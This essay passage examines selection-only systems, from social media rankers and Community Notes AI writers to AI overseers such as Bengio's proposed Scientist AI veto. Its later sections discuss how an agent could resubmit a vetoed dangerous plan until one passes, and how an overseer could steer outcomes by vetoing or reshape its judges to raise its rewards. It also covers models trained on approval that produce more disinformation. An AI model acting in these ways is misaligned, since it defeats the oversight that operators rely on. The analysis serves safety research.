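A language model trained on feedback learns faster than people do, and it is trained only to win, whereas people often care about other things too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts that an audience would prefer. Each model wrote two posts about the same news article, and another language model simulated 20 readers, who each picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning posts. In a second version, they also trained them to predict the readers' reasons.

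Another language model checked posts about new articles for disinformation, such as invented facts.

| Model and training | Wins against untrained version | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, winning posts and reasons | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, winning posts and reasons | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

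The largest increase El and Zou report in their abstract is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell, but posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common in all four cases, and so did disinformation in a similar test with election messages. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, yet one trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78, an error few readers would catch.

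The simulated readers may not react as real people do. El and Zou tested only sales pitches on real people, not whether real readers would reward the false posts. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Even so, the set-up matters for selection-only systems, because the simulated audience wrote none of the posts. In the first version of the training, the audience influenced the model only by choosing between two finished posts, which gives at most one bit of information per choice. Qwen's disinformation still more than doubled. It rose further in the second version, where the model also learned from the readers' written reasons. A ranker gives no reasons, but it could make the choices in the first version just as well. If AI accounts keep training on the engagement their posts get, the ranker and the writers together work like a single system that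 writes whatever scores highest, even though the ranker only selects.

The writers don't have to wait for engagement figures. Outsiders can run the ranker that X published in August 2026, so someone could have an AI draft 1,000 versions of a post, score them with the ranker and publish only the one that scores highest. The scores would be less accurate because they'd have to guess at viewers' histories, which X doesn't publish. But the selection would happen before the post entered the pool, so neither X nor its users could see the 999 rejected drafts.

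We couldn't tell when a pool has stopped being human-made by counting AI-made posts, because AI's part in a post varies. Somebody may use AI to correct the spelling, or type one sentence and publish the video AI generates from it. The share of AI-made posts in the pool can also be far from the share people see. If AI accounts supplied 10% of the posts in a pool and the ranker were three times as likely to show each of their posts as each human post, AI accounts' posts would fill 25% of the feed.

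For safety, whether the items were produced independently of the score matters more than whether humans wrote them. Take the thousand plans for repairing a dam, one of which has a hidden flaw. A quantilizer that draws at random from its top 10% picks the flawed plan at most 1% of the time. If the engineers learn what the quantilizer scores highly and skip expensive steps to raise their scores, five of the plans might be flawed, and the limit rises to 5%. The mathematics still holds, but the pool is no longer a sample of how engineers normally work. The engineers would lose the protection this way even if they wrote every word themselves. They could keep most of it while drafting with AI, provided that neither they nor the AI had any idea how the quantilizer would score the plans.

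## Does a better objective make selection safe?

Some people blame the harm from recommender feeds on the ranking formula rather than on ranking itself, because a ranker puts first whatever its formula scores highest. They think Facebook and X did damage by ranking for engagement, and that the same software would do good with a better goal. Several earlier results fit this view. Switching from X's 2023 weights to its 2026 weights was enough to put the invented tax guide above the invented taunt. People on X also felt warmer towards the opposing political party when researchers moved hostile posts down their feeds.

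The platform doesn't have to measure the better goal precisely, either. In the earlier invented feed, a post's value to readers was its quality minus its provocation, but the platform ranked by quality plus twice the provocation. The top post out of 1,000 was worth −1.45. Suppose the platform now uses a classifier, a model that scores posts for some trait, to estimate provocation, and subtracts three times the estimate from each post's score. If the estimates have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the top post is

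$$3.24 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 + 9\sigma^2}}$$

With perfect estimates this is 4.58, the highest value any ranker could reach with that pool. With $\sigma = 1$, where the errors vary as much as provocation, it is still 1.95. A crude correction can therefore turn a harmful ranker into a useful one, as long as the errors are random and nobody writes posts to exploit them.

### Five rankers on three platforms

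The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested better goals on real feeds. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit rankers, had expert judges choose three, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five rankers to participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The control group's feeds went through the same server, with the same delay, but kept the platform's order.

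The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) | Reported experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
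| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.51* | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | +0.19 | −0.068* |

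The two Bridging rankers only reordered the posts the platform had sent, usually about 50 at a time. The other three added posts from sources the researchers had chosen, but these rankers still only selected other people's posts.

Together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The index combines the feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometers alone, the drop was 1.5 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero.

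Stray and colleagues planned in advance to pool the rankers because they wanted to know whether informed researchers could reduce polarization by changing the platforms' algorithms. Pooling also makes a small effect easier to detect. A single ranker had to move the index by about 0.035 to reach significance, while the pooled group needed only about 0.024. The pooled result shows that the rankers reduced polarization a little on average, but it can't show that all five did.

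It also makes the evidence for reordering alone look stronger than it is. The two Bridging rankers together reduced polarization by 0.029, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The one that also moved toxic posts down did better than the other, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Stray and colleagues report that, averaged across all five rankers, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day from about three, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.20. These figures almost exactly match those for the two Bridging rankers, so they may leave out the other three. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise on X of 0.13 minutes. Either way, most of the rankers did not reduce time on X, which weakens the argument that a calmer feed must hurt business.

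Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Trust in other people rose slightly, but well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among participants whose feeds were ranked by Add News.

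Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered the first survey, and only 3,739 answered the last one. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranker they had, so dropout probably didn't cause the differences between groups. But people who keep a research extension on a desktop browser for months may not be typical users, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

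### Ranking by values that users choose

A platform could also let each user set the goal. In the system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built, the language model GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links and scores from 0 to 6 how strongly it expresses each of 19 basic values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1 with a slider. The score of post $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k \, v_{ik}$$

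where $w_k$ is the user's weight for value $k$ and $v_{ik}$ is the model's score for that value. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about a food bank that scores 5 for caring and 0 for wealth gets 5 points. A post about a millionaire giving away cars that scores 6 for caring and 4 for wealth gets 4, so the food bank comes first.

This is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, with values in place of predicted reactions. On average, GPT-4o's scores were closer to the human consensus than one human scorer's were (0.95 points away, compared with 1.07). However, a score of 0 can mean that a post is unrelated to a value or that the post attacks that value. For someone who wants more posts about protecting nature, a post mocking conservationists therefore ranks the same as a cake recipe.

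To find out whether people noticed the difference, the researchers showed them two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by values. In the first experiment, 141 people tried to identify the feed ranked by a value that had scored among their highest on a questionnaire. They picked correctly 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 90% when the value was protecting nature, but no better than chance (47%) when it was avoiding upsetting others.

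In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders to match their own preferences. Minutes later, those who had moved one slider picked out their own feed 73% of the time, and those who had moved more than one did so 62% of the time.

Recognition is also a modest test. Each experiment lasted one session, and neither measured whether people with value-ranked feeds became calmer, better informed or more satisfied. The system could choose only from posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected.

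### Notes that both sides find helpful

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which began in 2021 on what is now X. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X's algorithm only selects which notes everyone sees under the post. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

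The algorithm uses matrix factorization, which explains a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. It predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval that generosity and viewpoint can't explain, and a note needs a high $i_n$ to appear.

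The algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. It gives similar viewpoints to raters who tend to agree. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) says that in practice these viewpoints correspond to politics. The paper also says that the algorithm pulls $i_n$ towards zero, so a note with few ratings gets a low score.

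This made-up example has ten raters with a viewpoint of −1 (left) and five with a viewpoint of 1 (right). It leaves out $\mu$, $i_u$ and the pull towards zero.

| Note | Left raters who found it helpful | Right raters who found it helpful | Share of all raters | $f_n$ | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 67% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |

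The partisan note would win a simple vote, but the shared note has the higher $i_n$. If ten more left-leaning raters joined and all approved the partisan note, its share of the vote would rise to 80% but its $i_n$ would stay at 0.5, so one side can't get a note selected just by adding more raters.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of the system from September 2025 to March 2026, reports that the algorithm also holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most raters liked them.

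The selected notes seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, and another study that found reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Vaccines are a favourable subject, though, because notes about them can be checked against authoritative sources.

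Speed and coverage are weaker. The R Street Institute found that only 8.9% of human-written notes appeared under a post, mostly because the others never got enough ratings. Notes that did get a verdict typically waited about six hours for it, and many people may have read the post without the note by then.

### When AI began to write the notes

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI writers that propose notes. Only people can rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour, with the ratings also used to improve the AI writers.

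Within months, AI was writing much of Community Notes. Eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes that appeared each day, according to an early count in Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator. In June, a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team wrote 52%. The number of notes appearing each day grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

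At first, AI seems to have added to human work without replacing it. R Street Institute found that the number of notes written by people stayed fairly stable until March 2026. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month had fallen by 8.4%, but the community was already shrinking in 2025, when AI writers were active for only the last four months.

Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

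Raters credited the AI notes with good sources and neutral language more often than the human notes. Among critical ratings, 15% called the AI note argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. About the same share called the note incorrect (24% for AI notes and 23% for human notes), but a larger share called the AI note unnecessary (37%, compared with 26%), for example when it corrected a joke. AI notes drew fewer critical ratings overall, so they weren't necessarily incorrect as often as human notes. Still, the AI's lead seems to have come mainly from sourcing and tone.

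### Writers who aim at the new score

The Community Notes team's AI writer aims at a bridging score. In the system Miller and colleagues describe, two language models each draft up to three notes for a post, and one of the two was specially trained on what raters have found helpful. A third model predicts how people will rate each draft, and the system keeps the draft with the best prediction from each writer. Further models throw out drafts that they predict will fail. Once raters can see a note, another model checks its ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings.

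This is best-of-n followed by several more rounds of selection, and almost every step selects for raters' approval. In the largest of its four streams of posts, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks and submitted notes for 8,981, so raters never saw most of the drafts. It got notes displayed on 946 posts.

The process has clear benefits. It produced 52% of the displayed notes while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. When another writer proposed a note for the same post, the AI's surviving note came first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues also found that 42% of the posts with a displayed note had only AI notes. They take this as a sign that people saw no need to write another, though people may also have been busy with other posts.

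But Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views, not accuracy. A note that both sides like is probably more accurate than one that only one side likes, since each side has reason to look for the other's mistakes. That doesn't protect against mistakes both sides find plausible, and a system that drafts tens of thousands of notes and keeps the ones both sides like most will produce more of those mistakes than volunteers would. The 97% accuracy figure comes from notes written before AI systems began drafting them. To check whether it still holds, fact-checkers could grade a random sample of displayed notes every few months without knowing whether a person or AI wrote each one.

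The other new goals are proxies too. Stray and colleagues had to remove a classifier for nuance from their rankers because it mostly measured comment length. They noticed the problem before relying on the classifier, but a platform with dozens of classifiers might not. The Diverse Approval ranker used a language model's estimates of what average Republicans and Democrats would value, whereas Community Notes uses actual ratings from both camps. The researchers didn't systematically validate these estimates, and the ranker had the smallest effect on polarization.

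Writers had no reason to exploit rankers that so few of their readers used. Stray and colleagues expect that if platforms adopted such rankers for everyone, writers would become more constructive. Some probably would, but others would only imitate the style of constructive posts. The Uprank Bridging ranker gave equal weight to six traits, including personal stories, compassion and respect. Someone selling a fake cure could open with a story about a sick relative and a kind word for worried parents. If this raised the score for each of those three traits from 0.1 to 0.7, the post's total would rise by 0.3.

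Facebook's 2018 change is a warning because it also aimed for a better objective, and political parties still reported that attacks worked best.

### Who chooses the goal

If the goal determines whether ranking does good or harm, the people who set the goal have a lot of power. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers and judges chose goals for other people's feeds. Participants had agreed to changes in what they saw, but those who got the Add News or Challenging Stereotypes rankers reported worse experiences. It isn't obvious that a ranker is better if it makes people less polarized but they like the result less.

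Letting users choose avoids that problem but can make feeds one-sided. When earlier researchers ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, the readers were spared attacks on their own side but still saw attacks on the other. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that people could likewise shut out every value they don't share, so they suggest limiting how far any user can move a value's prominence from what is usual in the population. They also recognize that a platform or government could use the same sliders to impose its values on everyone.

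Community Notes spreads the choice among the most people, because thousands of volunteers rate the notes. X still chooses the formula and how high a note must score to be shown. Under that formula, either side can also block a note by consistently rejecting it, even if the note is true, as the partisan note in the example might have been.

### Small effects and weak selection

Better goals have had small effects so far. A ranker may have little influence on how people feel about politics, whatever its goal, in which case the choice of goal won't do much good or harm. Or the new rankers may have had too little control to show how much influence ranking can have.

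The Bridging rankers had less control than a platform does. Before they saw any posts, the platform had already used its own objective to cut 1,500 candidates to 50, which takes about 4.9 bits of selection. If a participant then read ten of the 50, choosing which ten took only about 2.3 bits more. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Their friends and the people who wrote the posts saw no change.

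A good goal had a small effect with this little control, and a bad one probably would too. The earlier experiment on X supports this, because adding hostile posts and removing them changed feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions. But we can't infer much from that about a ranker that controls the whole feed on every device for years. If such a ranker could do much more good than these did, it could probably do much more harm as well. A better goal would protect people only as long as the company kept it.

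A platform could test this by giving a ranker with one of these goals more control in some cities than in others. In some, it would only reorder the final 50 posts. In others, it would choose from all the candidates for every user, on both phones and computers. If the effects stayed near 0.03 standard deviations as the ranker's control increased, that would suggest ranking has little effect on these attitudes. If they grew, the small effects found so far would mostly reflect the limits of the experiments rather than the safety of selection. The test would need to run long enough for writers to notice which posts were doing well.

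## What the feed evidence implies for AI overseers that only select

An AI overseer judges what people or other AIs propose. It might rank research plans, choose the winning bid for a road or block a dangerous command. An overseer that can only pick, rank or veto is a selection-only system, like a feed. It shares the main weakness of feeds, which is that a bad score can make its choices worse than random ones, even if people wrote everything it chooses from.

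The reassuring findings about feeds are less useful for judging AI overseers. In most feed experiments, opinions changed only slightly on average, but an overseer can do enormous harm by picking one flawed plan for a dam.

| | Social media feed | AI overseer | Does the feed evidence carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pool | About 1,500 posts or more per request | Anything from two bids to thousands of applications | Yes for long lists, much less for short ones |
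| Who writes the pool | Users, publishers and AI, who can all see which posts do well | Researchers, bidders, applicants or AI | Yes, if authors can learn what gets picked |
| Number of repeated choices | Dozens of posts per visit, for years | From one decision to thousands a week | Only where many choices add up, as in hiring |
| Feedback signal | Likes, replies and viewing time, within seconds | Expert ratings, results after months or years, or nothing | The trouble with proxies does, but the pull towards anger probably doesn't |
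| Whether the answer changes the outcome | A little, because posts that people see get more replies | A lot, because often only the chosen plan gets tried | Partly, since feeds understate the problem |
| Who can reverse it | The user can scroll on, though new follows remain | A manager, court or appeals panel, if anyone notices in time | No, because a bad post usually costs seconds |

The most important difference between feeds and overseers may be the feedback they get. A platform can check within seconds whether it predicted a reply correctly, but a funder never learns how the rejected projects would have done, so an overseer's scores can stay wrong for years. On the other hand, there is no particular reason to expect an overseer that doesn't learn from replies to favour hostile text, and its biases will probably be different.

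### Choosing among research plans

If AI speeds up AI development, safety researchers may need AI to speed up their work too, including deciding which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can make that choice. Each model saw two plans for AI safety research and had to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred.

AI wrote all the proposals in the test. Baig and colleagues started from 93 human-written proposals and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to them. A system built on the same model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other.

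The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77%.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. The test covered 19 models, and on 92 pairs a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best score would average about 60%. This is the optimizer's curse again, with models in place of projects. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and made a similar gain when it had to score one plan at a time, which is evidence against pure luck.

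Being good at other work didn't help much. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks.

The human figure also needs qualifying. Before their discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, and rose again when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with large gaps in score. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the models had no chance to discuss the plans. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each plan, which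 is very little for a project that might take four months.

### What the models got wrong

Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two plans changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to plans that neatly answered the question at the top of the page, despite instructions not to focus on this.

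Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose plans answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose plans answered the same question right, well below chance. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is familiar. Answering the question well is generally a reasonable sign of quality, but it stops being useful when every plan in the pool was written to answer the same question.

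The test may have been harder for AI judges because Opus 4.6 had put the plans through several rounds of best-of-n before the ten researchers scored them. That removed many of the plans that an AI could recognise as bad, so the remaining differences may have been mostly ones that models struggle to see. Plans written by human researchers, the case that defenders of selection-only systems care about, might be easier to judge, but TASTE leaves this open.

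How useful is an overseer that gets 60% of pairs right? If its scores and the researchers' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, they agree on a random pair with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. The plan ranked first out of 1,000 would then be 1.0 standard deviations better than average for the weaker judge and 2.4 for the stronger one. Both figures are too high, because the test kept only pairs with clear differences, and agreement on random pairs would be lower. They also assume that the judge's errors still follow a bell curve at the top of the list, in which case even a poor judge is worth using. If the errors don't, a bias toward tidy answers can do far more damage when the judge picks from 1,000 plans than when it picks from two.

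The results look very different when experiments can settle who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments one at a time, a separate coding agent ran them, and Sherburn compared how much computing the models and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models designed their own experiments rather than only selecting among them, but the result suggests that AI is weak at judging plans mainly when only expert opinion can grade the answer.

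### Do convincing plans work?

An overseer that always agreed with researchers would still only find the plans that researchers like. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have argued for years about how much this matters. Some hope to build an AI just capable enough to do alignment research and have people check its work. They argue that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Critics say that an AI searching for whatever impresses reviewers will also find whatever fools them.

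The critics have a counting argument, with made-up but useful numbers. Of all the possible documents of a certain length, perhaps $2^{200}$ would look like promising alignment plans to a reviewer, and only $2^{100}$ of those would work. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would find a working plan with probability

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100}$$

The system is 100 bits of selection short, and selecting harder for documents that look promising can't supply them. Giving reviewers more time helps, but even if five years of study cut the number of convincing documents to $2^{150}$, the system would still be 50 bits short.

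Defenders reply that this argument applies equally to human authors. Most documents that could convince a reviewer are wrong, whoever writes them, yet human researchers do produce plans that work. They follow a line of reasoning and mostly try to get it right, rather than picking at random from everything that sounds convincing. The critics largely accept this, and take it as a reason to trust human plans more than AI ones. A person's mistakes are usually honest, but an AI rewarded for approval may have searched for the mistakes reviewers miss.

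This favors an overseer that only chooses among human-written plans. If a quarter of the convincing plans that people write would work, the overseer is 2 bits short rather than 100. It loses this advantage if people write plans to please it, or get them from an AI trained to win approval.

The two sides also disagree about how easily people can recognise good work. Defenders point to cryptography, where recognising a flaw in a cipher once it has been pointed out is easier than finding it. Critics answer that cryptographers spent far longer learning to tell good ciphers from bad ones than they spent designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, and that nobody has proved AES secure. Most people in the debate would say that work is easy to judge in mathematics and hard to judge in philosophy, with alignment somewhere in between.

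The disagreements among TASTE's researchers suggest it is nearer the hard end. Only 17% arose because somebody had misread a plan, while 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from differences over what makes a plan valuable. More careful reading would fix only the misreadings. Small experiments would settle some of the factual disputes, and running them is probably a better use of an overseer's time than scoring the same text again.

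Reviewers can also reject many good plans, provided they accept very few bad ones, because an AI can write more. AI critics that point out hidden flaws could make reviewers stricter in the right places. Neither helps if a reviewer prefers bad plans to good ones. This happened in the best-of-n experiments on test questions, where the reward model chose worse answers as the pool grew. The defenders seem right about short lists of honest human plans, but their critics seem right about thousands of AI drafts that compete for a reviewer's approval.

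### Screening papers and job applications

Conferences and employers have much longer lists to screen than most research funders do, and applicants adapt their text to AI judges much as people who post on feeds adapt to the ranker. A screening mistake can keep affecting one person, whereas a feed's mistakes are spread over many posts and users.

Suppose a well-qualified applicant with an unusual career applies to ten employers, and any given screening system has a 30% chance of rejecting her. If each employer uses a different system and the systems' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same system and it treats her application the same way each time, the chance is 30%. An employer looking only at its own vacancy would see the same error rate in both cases. Shared screening would create the same problem for authors, who can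 normally send a rejected paper somewhere else.

Employers also can't easily spot these mistakes. They see how their new staff perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done. An AI that learns from such records will never discover that it underrates a certain kind of applicant if nobody of that kind gets hired. X's feed partly avoids this problem by giving a place to a little-seen post. An employer could do something similar by interviewing one applicant at random for every ten that the AI chooses.

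### Albania's AI minister

The most famous AI overseer is Diella, which is meant to oversee public tenders in Albania but has overseen little so far. The government launched it as a chatbot in January 2025, and later that year Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister in charge of public procurement. Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", Tirana Times reported. The president's decree keeps a human accountable by making Rama directly responsible for Diella.

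Rama's government was still preparing to build the system for handling tenders when he described its progress at a 2026 press conference. According to his account, which the Albanian Government published, experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had approved them. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, then review and evaluate the bids. Anyone who objected would be able to have the whole process reviewed by hand.

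The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has since aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, probably 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that Rama told a forum in Paris in November 2026 that Albania was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI. A week later, Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video, and Kokonozi (2026) announced in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. These plans and announcements do not show an AI choosing a winning bid.

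If the government builds Diella as Rama described it, the system will do more than select among bids. It will also draft technical specifications and calculate the maximum price. Whoever writes the specification can often determine who wins. For example, a tender for buses might require a type of door that only one manufacturer makes, and that manufacturer would then win even if the bids were compared honestly.

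Choosing among bids gives an AI much less power. By the government's figures, Albanian tenders attract 3.7 bidders on average, so picking the winner takes about two bits of selection. In 23.5% of contracts there is only one bidder, which the overseer can only accept or reject. With around four bids, an AI with a slightly wrong score has few options to search. The feed evidence about large pools therefore hardly applies, and the danger comes from the people who control the pool of bids and the system.

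That danger is already a practical concern in Albania. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but nobody had been indicted by mid-August. The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that on 26 August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group.

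A promise of manual review does little to help a company reverse an overseer's decision if the company is afraid to ask for a review. Prosecutors in this case suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened him with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. IntelliNews also notes that the government has yet to set out fully how Diella will oversee tenders.

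### A veto with a default

A ranking always puts something first, even if everything on the list is terrible. If the overseer has a veto, it can reject the whole list, and a default then takes effect, such as doing nothing or passing the decision to a person.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and colleagues proposed one such system in 2025. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Among other uses, it could serve as a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that take actions. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

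This gives a stronger guarantee than ranking does. Let $a$ be the action the agent proposes, $d$ the default and $c$ the harm each would do, which is never negative. Whatever the veto decides, the outcome is either $a$ or $d$, so

$$c(\text{outcome}) \le c(a) + c(d)$$

If the default after a veto is harmless, even a very bad veto can't make outcomes worse than the agent would have made them alone. A ranker with a bad score can make them worse, because it may pick the one harmful item in a thousand that nobody would otherwise have chosen. A veto also selects much less strongly. One that lets 80% of proposals through applies about 0.3 bits of selection, compared with about 10 bits for choosing the top item out of 1,000.

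The guarantee assumes that the agent makes the same proposal it would have made without the veto, and makes it only once. Suppose a veto catches 95% of dangerous plans, and an agent keeps rewriting a dangerous plan until one version passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the agent has a better than 50% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Operators can prevent this by limiting resubmissions, or by treating a blocked plan as a reason to investigate the agent. With either measure, they lose some good plans that needed a second draft.

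An overseer can also use vetoes to choose a plan. If ten plans arrive one at a time and the overseer blocks the first nine, it has in effect picked the tenth. An AI that wanted a particular outcome could bring it about this way without proposing anything. Limiting the number of vetoes would restrict this power, but the overseer might then have to let a dangerous plan through.

Whether it is safe for an overseer to block an option depends largely on what happens instead. On a feed, another post takes the place of a blocked one, and little harm is done. The experiment that pushed hostile posts far down people's feeds on X came close to a veto, and it didn't measurably change how much people used the site. But if engineers have to repair a cracked dam before the spring floods, an overseer that blocks every plan leaves the dam cracked when the floods come. Sending the decision to a person is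 safer, provided that person has time to read the plans and doesn't just trust the machine.

Small risks also add up. Suppose an overseer approves any action with less than a 0.1% chance of disaster, and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions just under that limit. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A limit on the total risk of the series would be safer, but the agent would have to stop once it reached that limit, perhaps halfway through an important task.

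### Safeguards and what they cost

A short list limits how far an inaccurate score can skew the choice, but it also limits how much an accurate score can improve it. On average, the best of ten plans is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is 3.24 above it. Someone also has to cut the thousand plans to ten. If the overseer does this, it still searches all thousand. If people do it, they have to read all thousand, unless they draw ten at random, which discards most of the good ones.

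Choosing at random among the top-scoring options, as a quantilizer does, protects against a plan that ranks first because it is flawed. But if the score is accurate, a random plan from the top 10% is on average only 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so with a pool of 1,000 the overseer gives up nearly half of what it could have gained by picking the top plan. With four bids, the method does nothing, because the top 10% contains only one bid. Losing bidders may also find it hard to accept that a company with a lower score won by lottery, and someone would have to show them that the draw was honest.

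One-off rewards, given separately for each decision, address a different failure, in which an overseer makes choices that raise its later rewards by changing the people who judge it. They remove much of the incentive to do this, although it can return if the operators keep whichever version has the best long-run record. One-off rewards work worst when results come slowly. A research project may take a year to succeed or fail. If the overseer has to be rewarded within a week, the reward can only reflect how good the plan looked to reviewers, which brings back the problem of convincing plans that don't work. Waiting a year for each reward lets it reflect the project's actual result but gives the overseer very little to learn from.

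Comparing the overseer's picks with random ones shows whether it selects better than chance, which is otherwise hard to tell. The judges must not know which picks are the overseer's. A funder running this test has to spend money on randomly chosen projects, and may need many comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 200 comparisons if the overseer's project wins 60% of the time, and about 25 if it wins 77% of the time. Few funders start 200 pairs of projects in a year. The most dangerous decisions, such as which dam to build, shouldn't be made at random, so for those the comparison has to use simulations or past cases.

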